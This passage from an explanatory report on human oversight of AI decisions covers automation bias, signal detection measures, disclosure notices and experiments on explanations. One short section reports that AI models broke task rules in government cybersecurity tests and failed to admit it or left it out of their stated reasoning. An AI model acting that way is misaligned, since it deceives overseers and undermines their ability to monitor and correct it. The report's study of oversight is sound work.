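A trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, avoids that problem by giving two groups the same cases. The participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other group's contained none.

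The 44 physicians in the results scored an average of 84.9 percent with error-free recommendations and 73.3 percent with the flawed ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap on those cases was about 23 points. Neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the model was enough to protect the physicians from its errors. The trial doesn't show that they would have done better without AI, because both groups had it. The flawed recommendations were also wrong in half of all cases, a much higher error rate than most hospitals would accept. The trial was small, and its registry entry, *Trust or Verify*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover.

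### Sensitivity and readiness to override

All of these experiments measure how often people accept a wrong output. An overseer can improve on that measure just by rejecting more outputs, including correct ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect a faint signal in background noise. For an overseer, the signal is a system error.

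Suppose every output gives the overseer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong outputs usually, but not always, look more suspicious than right ones, and the overseer overrides any output that looks suspicious enough. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how suspicious an output has to look before the overseer overrides it. Two overseers can be equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but one may override five times as often because she has a lower threshold.

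Researchers calculate both quantities from two rates. *H* is the share of the system's errors that the overseer overrides, and *F* is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer overrides by mistake. In the terms used earlier, *H* is 1 minus overreliance and *F* is underreliance. With *Z* converting each share into a position on a standard bell curve, the usual formulas are

sensitivity: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

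threshold: *c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

An overseer who overrides at random has equal *H* and *F*, so *d′* is zero. A higher *c* means the overseer is more reluctant to override.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 950 right. An overseer catches 40 percent of its errors and wrongly overrides 4 percent of its correct outputs. She fixes 20 of the 50 wrong decisions and spoils 38 of the 950 right ones, so accuracy falls from 95 percent to 93.2 percent. Her sensitivity is about 1.5, which means she can tell correct outputs from errors much better than chance. She still lowers accuracy because correct outputs outnumber errors by 19 to 1, and at that ratio even a 4 percent rate of false alarms spoils more decisions than she fixes.

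The table compares her with other overseers of the same system.

| Overseer | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Fixed | Spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| The overseer above | 40% | 4% | 20 | 38 | 93.2% |
| Same sensitivity, more suspicious | 80% | 25.6% | 40 | 243 | 74.7% |
| Same sensitivity, best threshold | 11.2% | 0.33% | 5.6 | 3.1 | 95.2% |
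| Higher sensitivity | 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 97.1% |

If the overseer becomes more suspicious without getting better at recognising errors, she catches twice as many but wrongly overrides almost a quarter of all decisions. If she uses the best threshold for overriding, she overrides only about 9 cases in 1,000 and does barely better than if she accepted everything. Only getting better at recognising errors (higher sensitivity) makes a large difference. A deployer that counts only the errors its staff catch would rate the suspicious overseer as highly as the sensitive one.

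Expertise may improve sensitivity without changing the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) asked 290 people in Britain to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some received AI recommendations that were right 70 percent of the time. The recommendations made people more willing to say a theme was present but did not significantly change sensitivity or overall accuracy. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, and the study measured their threshold for reporting a theme, not for overriding the AI. Even so, the mammography results are consistent with experienced radiologists seeing more in each image while a suggestion still shifts how much evidence they require.

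Signal detection also requires someone to decide what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, where errors are harder to define. *Automation Bias in the AI Act (2025)* uses their example of a hiring system that invites four of ten male candidates and three of ten female candidates to an interview. The women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's, which is below the minimum set by the system's provider. An overseer might reasonably see no unfairness in a difference of one invitation and accept the output. Her decision would then be a missed error by the provider's standard but correct by her own.

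### When deferring to the system is reasonable

The 1,000-case example supports an objection to much of this research. Sterz and colleagues note that developers often build AI systems to make better decisions than human experts can. If the overseer would do worse alone, it seems unfair to call every wrong output she accepts a sign of bias. Overreliance alone cannot show that she acted unreasonably, since it would be 100 percent if she accepted every output, even if that were her best policy.

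The objection is weaker for the flight simulator study. Skitka's students knew their gauges were always right, and on average they thought the aid gave correct instructions only 82 percent of the time. To be accurate, they should have followed the gauges whenever the two disagreed. Saving effort is the only possible defence of their behaviour. The radiologists have a better excuse, because the first ten suggestions they saw were all correct and they had no perfect instrument to check the rest against.

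Accuracy also gives all mistakes the same weight. The overseer in the example fixes 20 decisions and spoils 38, so she does more good than harm if leaving one of the system's errors in place is more than 1.9 times as harmful as spoiling a correct decision. That could easily be true in screening for a treatable cancer, if a wrong override leads only to another scan. It is less likely for benefit claims if many of her overrides turn correct approvals into refusals.

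She can also defer only in some cases. She catches errors at ten times the rate at which she overrides correct outputs, so her overrides improve accuracy in any group of cases where the system is wrong more than one time in eleven. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases are of an unusual type and contain 20 of the system's 50 errors. If she reviews only those cases, with the same rates as before, she corrects 8 errors and introduces about 3, and overall accuracy rises to about 95.5 percent. This requires her to know which cases are unusual and to keep paying attention to them after weeks in which the system has made no obvious mistakes.

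## Whether people understand what is disclosed to them

An overseer who plans to review only the unusual cases has to identify them, usually by reading a document that the provider or deployer wrote. A claimant who wants to contest a refusal has to start from the decision letter. Either of them may ignore the document, misread it, or understand it and still get the wrong idea of the system because the document describes it badly.

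### Explanations that people skip

In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one classified by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could look at the AI's risk scores, and many were also offered an explanation of them. About 80 percent chose to see the scores, but only about 45 percent of those offered an explanation chose to see it.

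Some participants earned a larger bonus if the loans were repaid, while others earned a bonus that did not depend on repayment. The first group was more likely to look at the prediction but less likely to look at the explanation, especially if they knew that the explanation might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness auditing, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than the second group.

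Participants were avoiding more than extra reading. Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), included a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. With these arbitrary details, the gap between the two groups almost vanished. Participants who learned that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its profitable recommendation, so those who wanted the bonus had a reason to avoid finding out.

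Self-interest explains only part of the result, since many people with no stake in repayment also skipped the explanation. Still, a bank that pays loan officers based on whether loans are repaid, and puts explanations behind a button, should expect some officers never to press it. If the bank showed the explanation by default, officers would no longer have to choose to open it, but they might still not read it.

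People may also fail to see when an explanation would be useful. In another of Chan's experiments, participants judged a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had not worked for two years. They said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the employment gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew not to trust the label if it depended on the gap. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 percent, and it rose (by 23.7 percent) only when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

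A claimant who changed address twice last year is in a similar position. She knows the innocent reason for the moves, and she could learn from an explanation whether they contributed to the refusal of her claim. Chan's result suggests that she may not think to ask for an explanation.

Experienced overseers also take shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who supervise AI agents that plan and carry out programming tasks on their own. Developers can usually read all the code an agent writes, so disclosure is close to complete. But the interviewees found the code difficult to review, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so developers elsewhere may have different habits.

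### The case against mandatory disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws requiring disclosure usually fail, because people receive far more disclosures than they could read and often lack the background knowledge to use the ones they do read. They add that many people don't want to make the decision the disclosure is meant to inform. They also doubt that simpler wording would help much, because shortening a form doesn't make the choice itself less complicated.

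A disclosure can work even if most people never read or understand it. A few careful customers, or a comparison website, may be enough to make a lender drop a bad term. A standard figure can also help people compare products even if they do not understand the calculation behind it.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), ran an online experiment on how people use information about the cost of credit. Participants had a poor understanding of the annual percentage rate (APR), which expresses the cost of a loan as a yearly rate, but relied on it anyway. Many assumed that a lower APR meant a lower total cost, which is a reliable assumption only for loans of the same size and length. Borrowing £1,000 at 20 percent APR and repaying it monthly over one year costs about £102 in interest. Borrowing the same amount at 15 percent and repaying it monthly over three years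 costs about £231.

The reply is also weaker for automated decisions than for loans. If the DWP refuses a claimant an advance, she can't take her claim to a competitor. Another claimant's careful reading won't correct a mistake in her file, so she has to understand at least some of the disclosure herself.

### What readers learn from a notice

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested how much people learn from notices about credit decisions. They recruited 8,860 British adults, who imagined themselves as five credit card applicants in turn and decided whether to accept or challenge each decision. They then answered three questions about how the algorithm worked. Each person saw one of four kinds of notice:

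- Data: the information about the applicant that the algorithm could use, where it came from, and the average for past applicants.
- Factors: only the information that the algorithm had considered, with its importance and whether it helped or hurt the application.
- Combined: the factors, with the sources and averages added.
- Combined with rule: the same, plus the exact rule that the algorithm had applied.

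The table gives approximate results, calculated from the rounded differences that Belton and colleagues report.

| | Data | Factors | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew what the algorithm was used for | 46% | 41% | 45% | 34% |
| Knew whether debt collections helped or hurt | 86% | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Knew which factor was most important | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
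| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| Judged the five decisions correctly | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

People clearly learned which factor was most important from the list of factors. But the scores overstate how much they learned, because 67 percent got this right from the data notice, which did not rank the factors. They presumably guessed that a lender would care most about unpaid debts. The question about debt collections was even easier to answer from common sense, so correct answers to it are weak evidence that anyone learned from a notice.

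The low scores on the algorithm's purpose are more worrying. The sample notices in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) all contain the same passage explaining that the tool does not make decisions on its own, but helps credit card officers find applications that might be riskier. Fewer than half of the participants picked the matching answer. Adding the rule to the combined notice, with no other change, lowered the share of correct answers from about 45 to 34 percent. Perhaps an exact rule that ends in "reject" makes it look as if the algorithm decides alone.

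This mistake could matter to someone who wants to contest a decision. An applicant who believes a computer made the decision by itself may not realise she could ask an officer to look at it again.

Belton and colleagues used realistic notices about imaginary applicants and paid participants for correct answers. Real applicants have more at stake but are not paid to read carefully, so they could do better or worse.

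### Information overload

Adding the rule also made people worse at noticing bad decisions. One imaginary applicant earned £180,000 a year, but the algorithm refused him because of a debt collection and ignored everything else. Of the people who saw the combined notice, 71 percent challenged this decision, compared with 59 percent of those who also saw the rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that the rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether the rule was good. They also suggest, more simply, that mistakes are harder to spot when there is more to read.

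The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if they had predicted that the applicant would keep up with payments. But a cautious lender might refuse anyone with a recent debt collection, and some participants may have accepted the refusal for that reason.

An older series of experiments found a similar problem with a different task. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked a total of 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a simple formula that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. People saw a version with either two or eight inputs, and were shown either how much each input added to the price or only the final figure. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave almost the same predictions, so the groups differed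 mainly in how much they knew about the model.

To measure comprehension, the researchers had people guess the model's prediction before seeing it. People who saw the workings of the two-input model guessed best. Those who saw the workings of the eight-input model guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no workings. Showing the workings therefore helped people understand a simple model but confused them about a more complicated one. The researchers had not planned the analysis of the eight-input group, but the result appeared in both of the first two experiments.

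The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment much too high. People who were shown the model's workings could have spotted the problem from that figure, yet they corrected the price less than people who were not shown them. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices. In the earlier formula for the share of errors corrected, this means that *d*₁ was lower than *d*₀.

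Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people had overlooked the odd layout because they were busy studying the formula. Two further experiments support this. When people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, those who saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than participants had previously. When the researchers added a line of text pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between people who saw the workings and people who didn't essentially disappeared.

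Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, try to put overload into mathematical form. They describe a person's sense of control as a quantity that grows or shrinks at the rate

μ(*I*) = μ₀ − β*I* − γ*I*²,

where *I* is the amount of information the person receives and the other terms are positive constants. With little information the rate is positive, and the person stays engaged. Above some level it turns negative, and the person eventually gives up. On this model, the best policy is to give people information while they are fresh and hold it back when they are tired. But the formula already assumes that information drains people, so the simulations cannot confirm that it does. Margondai and Mouloua list experiments that could test the idea, such as recording when people stop using an AI's help as its explanations get longer.

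### Feeling informed

People often think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Psychologists call this the "illusion of explanatory depth". It tends to weaken when people have to explain the thing themselves.

Chromik et al. (2021) looked for the illusion in people learning about an AI system from explanations of its individual outputs. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Coloured cells showed which facts had raised or lowered each estimate. Participants could load more requests, or invent a borrower and see what the AI predicted.

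Chromik et al. found that participants rated their own understanding of an AI lower once that understanding was tested. They studied 40 people under supervision and 107 online workers with university degrees. Participants explored the table for up to ten minutes, then rated their understanding on a seven-point scale. They rated it again after writing an explanation of 50 to 100 words, after answering eight questions about what the AI would predict, and after seeing their results.

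Belton and colleagues later found a similar mismatch in people's confidence. Compared with people who saw the data notice, those who saw any of the three more detailed notices were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision but worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones. More than 90 percent of people in every group called the information helpful. A lender that chose a notice by asking customers whether it told them enough would pick the one with the rule, which produced the least accurate judgements of the four.

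An overseer with this illusion may not ask for help or training, since she thinks she already understands the system. A deployer could follow Chromik et al. and ask her to predict what the system will do in a few cases before she starts work. This takes longer than having her sign that she has read the manual, but it would reveal gaps in her understanding that neither she nor the deployer knew about.

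### Explanations that do not match the system

A person can also understand an explanation and still be wrong about the system. Many explanations come from a separate program that approximates the model after it has produced its output. The loan website used SHAP, a common method of this kind that changes a model's inputs, observes how the output changes, and assigns each input a share of the result. The average risk in the website's data was 32 percent. Having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's estimated risk by 7 percentage points.

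These shares always add up to the model's actual output. However, Chromik et al. warn that they hide interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. Consider an invented model that scores benefit claims for fraud risk:

| Claimant's file | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither a recent move nor a new bank account | 10 |
| Recent move only | 10 |
| New bank account only | 10 |
| Both | 50 |

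To explain a score of 50, the method adds the two facts in each possible order and takes the average. If it adds the move first, the move contributes 0 and the bank account 40. In the other order, the bank account contributes 0 and the move 40. Each fact therefore gets a share of 20, and the explanation reads "recent move +20, new bank account +20". (In practice, SHAP usually starts from an average case, not from an empty file as here.)

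The sum is correct, since 10 + 20 + 20 = 50. But a caseworker who reads the explanation will probably expect a claimant with only a recent move to score 30, when the real score is 10. The claimant may think she has to explain both facts to bring her score back to normal, but if the bank account turned out to be someone else's, correcting that one mistake would be enough.

A disclosure can be accurate without being understandable, and vice versa. Belton and colleagues showed people the exact rule behind the decision, and people still did worse with it.

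Language models raise a more serious difficulty, because nothing guarantees that a model's explanation describes the calculation behind its recommendation. If a caseworker asks a model why it recommended refusing a claim, the model generates its answer like any other text, one word or part of a word at a time, and may just produce the sort of reasons that usually accompany a refusal. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input, but the model can still do important parts of the work in internal calculations that never appear in the text.

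Recent tests have found this gap in practice. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that models broke the rules of their tasks in tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. The models often did not report this when the testers asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning.

In December 2026, AISI published further findings on monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026)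 add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

AISI studied AI agents that carry out long tasks, which is quite different from explaining a benefit decision to a caseworker. Its findings give a deployer good grounds to check a model's stated reasons before passing them on, but they don't show that those reasons are usually false.

One way to check a model's explanation is to change the fact given as the reason. If the stated reason for recommending a refusal is that the file has no tenancy agreement, a tester can add one and run the case again. If the recommendation is still to refuse, the missing agreement was not the whole reason. The tester should repeat the test several times, because a language model's answer to the same question may vary between runs. A changed recommendation is weaker evidence, because it shows that the agreement matters but not that the explanation is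 complete. An ordinary claimant can't run this test unless the deployer lets her submit changed versions of her own case.

### Formats, readers and time

Letting people change a case and see how the result changes can also help them learn how a system works. In an experiment in August 2018, 199 online workers in the United States studied an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong accept to strong reject. About 70 percent of the workers knew little or nothing about algorithms. One group of workers saw only a list of the facts the algorithm considered. The others saw either a fixed set of student profiles or a profile they could edit, with or without a chart of how the algorithm had added up its score.

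They all then answered 12 questions about what the algorithm would do. Some questions hid the names of the facts involved, so that people could not rely on common sense as they could with the credit notices. The table shows the average results.

| What people saw | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent | Own rating of understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
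| Fixed profiles and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Editable profile | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Editable profile and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 |

The editable profiles helped most, adding about two correct answers compared with the fixed ones. The chart added about one, but it did not make people feel they understood the algorithm better, perhaps because it showed them how complicated the algorithm was. None of the versions changed how much people trusted the algorithm.

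People with a university degree answered about one more question correctly than people without one, but neither group benefited noticeably more from the formats. People who were more comfortable with technology rated their own understanding higher but scored no better, which suggests that confidence with computers is not a good reason to choose someone as an overseer.

People who could edit a profile spent more than four minutes longer than those who saw fixed profiles. Compared with the plain list, every version added 0.4 to 0.5 correct answers per extra minute, so the editable profiles may have worked mainly by keeping people interested for longer. The experiment can't separate that effect from any benefit of the format itself. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong. The experiment is also old, and Belton and colleagues tested only fixed tables in 2025, so their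 results can't confirm the advantage of editable formats.

An overseer could spend the extra seven minutes once, before starting work, and use what she learned on hundreds of files, at least until the provider updates the model. If she needed the extra time for every file, 50 files would take almost six hours longer. The claimant has to spend the seven minutes on a single decision, probably while also looking for another way to pay the rent.

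## Whether explanations stop people from following wrong advice

An overseer can understand an explanation and still follow bad advice. She might learn which facts raised a claimant's risk score, find the list reasonable, and never open the file that would clear him. Comprehension tests don't detect this problem because they measure whether people can predict what a system will do, not whether they can judge if it is right. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which people make decisions with a system's advice, some of which is wrong.

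### The standard experiment

Researchers start with cases whose correct answers they know, such as X-rays, product reviews or old criminal records. A real or simulated system gives advice on each case, and the researchers choose or alter the cases so that a known share of the advice is wrong. They then randomly assign participants to see either the advice alone or the advice with an explanation. Both groups get the same cases and advice, so any difference in their behavior is probably due to the explanation.

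Some researchers add a group that gets no advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 24 physicians worked unaided while 77 others received a language model's advice in one of three formats. Comparing an unaided group with people who get explained advice shows whether the advice and explanation together help, but not how much the explanation contributed.

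Studies need to score decisions separately for right and wrong advice, because people who follow wrong advice less often may simply be rejecting all advice more often.

Researchers make wrong advice common, often between a sixth and a half of all cases, so that they have enough mistakes to study. An official whose system is wrong once in a hundred cases has less reason to stay alert, so these experiments may show people at their most careful.

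### Small average gains

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 27 articles, all of which measured how many decisions people got right. Among the 7,706 participants in the comparison between explained advice and advice alone, those who saw explanations did better by 0.09 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

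A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. If it is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations means about one extra correct decision in every 110. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an explanation would outscore a randomly chosen person without one about 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if explanations had no effect.

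Haag found a much larger effect, 0.52 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.76), when comparing explained advice with no advice. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

Even the small gain from explanations may be an overestimate. Haag rated the risk that flaws in each study's methods had biased its result. For example, some researchers did not describe how they assigned people to groups, and some dropped more than a tenth of their participants from the analysis. In the low-risk studies, explanations improved performance by only 0.05 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain, compared with 0.28 in the high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, which includes zero.

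The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which inputs mattered, 0.07 for those that show similar past cases, and −0.02 for those that show changes that would have altered the result. But the intervals for the last two are wide, so either kind could still help or harm modestly.

Romeo and Conti looked at automation bias more directly, reviewing 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. They warn that an explanation that is too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. They expect getting people to check the advice themselves to help more. Their review excluded conference papers, where computer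 scientists publish much of their work on explanations.

### Why average accuracy cannot settle the question

Haag's averages count all decisions together, so they can rise even when people follow more wrong advice. In the imaginary welfare office, staff without explanations follow 72 of the 80 right recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The table shows three effects an explanation might have.

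| Effect of the explanation | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 12 | 80 |
| Staff trust all advice more | 76 | 13 | 83 |
| Staff get better at spotting wrong advice | 72 | 9 | 83 |
| Staff distrust all advice more | 68 | 11 | 77 |

Accuracy reaches 83 percent whether staff become more trusting or more discerning, but overreliance rises to 65 percent if they become more trusting and falls to 45 percent if they become more discerning.

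More generally, suppose that people choose between two answers, that a share *p* of the advice is right, and that an explanation makes people *x* percentage points more likely to follow any advice. Accuracy then changes by

*x* × (2*p* − 1).

In the welfare office this is 5 × (1.6 − 1) = 3 points. An explanation that only persuades people to follow the system will therefore improve accuracy whenever the system is right more than half the time. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) also warn that accuracy may rise only because people follow an accurate system more often.

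Earlier research had this problem. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent of the time with help from an AI. The AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. Participants would have done best by copying it, so anything that made them follow it more often would have looked like an improvement.

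*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time without AI, 87.7 percent with its prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. Even a large gain in overall accuracy would not have shown that the neurosurgeons were catching more of the AI's mistakes.

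In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several forms of explanation in a version of a research game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. Explanations often made people more accurate, but they did not reduce the errors that came from relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them. People also finished faster, which could mean that explanations made good advice easier to confirm or that people checked less.

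### More agreement, right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments so that copying the AI would not be the best strategy. They recruited 1,626 online workers in the United States for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, 84 percent for the reviews and 65 percent for the logic questions. On the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90 percent right, which nobody could do by always agreeing with the AI.

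About 100 people saw each version of a task. In the simplest version with AI help, people saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, for example, people got 82 percent right alone, 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent with highlighted words as well.

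These averages combined two opposite effects. People who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were more accurate than people who saw only its confidence when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when it was wrong. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people usually judged correctly on their own, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed these obvious mistakes and began to rely on the AI less.

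Neither result is very secure, because the AI was wrong about only eight of the 50 reviews in each set and seven of the 20 logic questions. A few unusual items could have made a large difference. The comparison group also saw the AI's confidence, which may have helped them spot some of the wrong answers and so reduced the added benefit of an explanation.

Bansal and colleagues also tried presenting both sides when the AI was unsure. For example, if a review began with praise and ended with a complaint, the AI highlighted evidence for both a positive and a negative reading. People agreed with the AI less often on these uncertain cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they could suspect an answer was wrong without knowing the right one.

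Better explanations did not solve the problem. One of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases in the reviews by hand, but this did not significantly improve accuracy over the AI's own highlights. Still, on the beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw the hand-picked phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

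Online workers judging beer reviews have little training and little at stake. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

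The clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI and were right 73 percent of the time. They then diagnosed six patients with an AI model's predictions. For three of these, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half the clinicians also saw explanations that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had used. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73 percent baseline, in percentage points.

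| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and explanations made little difference. Yet according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had a good reason to ignore the prediction.

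Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not reduce the harm, which is slightly stronger than their data support. They estimate that explanations raised clinicians' accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations could therefore have lowered accuracy slightly or recovered more than half of the accuracy lost with the biased model. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

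The clinicians' accuracy was slightly higher with explanations for both models. The explanations therefore do not seem to have made wrong predictions more convincing, unlike in two of the tasks Bansal and colleagues studied, but they did too little to make clinicians reject those predictions.

### Explanations that hide gender bias

A model's bias is not always so easy to see. Schoeffer and colleagues asked 600 members of the public to read 14 short online biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI gave an answer for each biography and was wrong six times. It labelled three women who were professors as teachers, and three men who were teachers as professors.

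Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and the rest saw highlighted words associated with gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "dance". The highlights came from two real models, which the researchers had trained on separate vocabularies and which gave the same advice on all 14 biographies. The job-related highlights therefore accurately reflected a model that used no obviously gendered words but made the same stereotyped mistakes as the other model.

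Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw explanations with gendered words thought the AI was less fair and overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw explanations with job-related words. But they overrode right and wrong advice alike. People who saw the job-related words were more inclined to accept stereotyped answers, such as the claim that a male teacher was a professor. Neither group was significantly more accurate than people who saw no explanation.

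In signal detection terms, the highlights changed how suspicious people were of certain advice but not how well they recognised errors. This change in suspicion narrowed the gap between women's and men's error rates when the highlights were gendered and widened it when they were job-related.

The gap can narrow even if nobody gets better at spotting mistakes. Twelve of the 14 recommendations fitted the stereotype, and half of those 12 were wrong. Someone who accepts all the advice gets 8 biographies right. He mistakes three of the four male teachers for professors but none of the three female teachers, a gap of 75 percentage points. If he instead tosses a coin to decide whether to follow each recommendation that fits the stereotype, on average he still gets 8 right, but he misjudges 37.5 percent of the male teachers and 50 percent of the female teachers. The outcome looks fairer, with a gap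 of only 12.5 points, because he makes mistakes about different people.

A deployer should be careful with explanations that list a model's inputs. If gender is not on the list, an overseer may conclude that the model treats women and men equally and check it less, even though other inputs can produce gender bias.

### Warning people about bias in parole decisions

Another approach is to tell people directly how biased a system is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to candidates with profiles built from real criminal records. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's bias against one ethnic group.

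The AI was simulated, and exactly half of its recommendations were right. The charts were made from random numbers, unrelated to whether a recommendation was correct. The experiment could therefore show whether a warning about bias changes people's behaviour, but the warning gave them no real help in finding errors.

Participants agreed with the AI 58.9 percent of the time without the chart and 56.6 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). Daish and colleagues use this agreement rate to measure automation bias, but it counts agreement with right and wrong recommendations alike. The rate could therefore stay the same even if the chart helped participants accept more right recommendations and reject more wrong ones.

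The accuracy figures make it possible to check. With *o* for overreliance and *u* for underreliance, and with half of the advice right,

agreement = ½ × (1 − *u*) + ½ × *o*

accuracy = ½ × (1 − *u*) + ½ × (1 − *o*).

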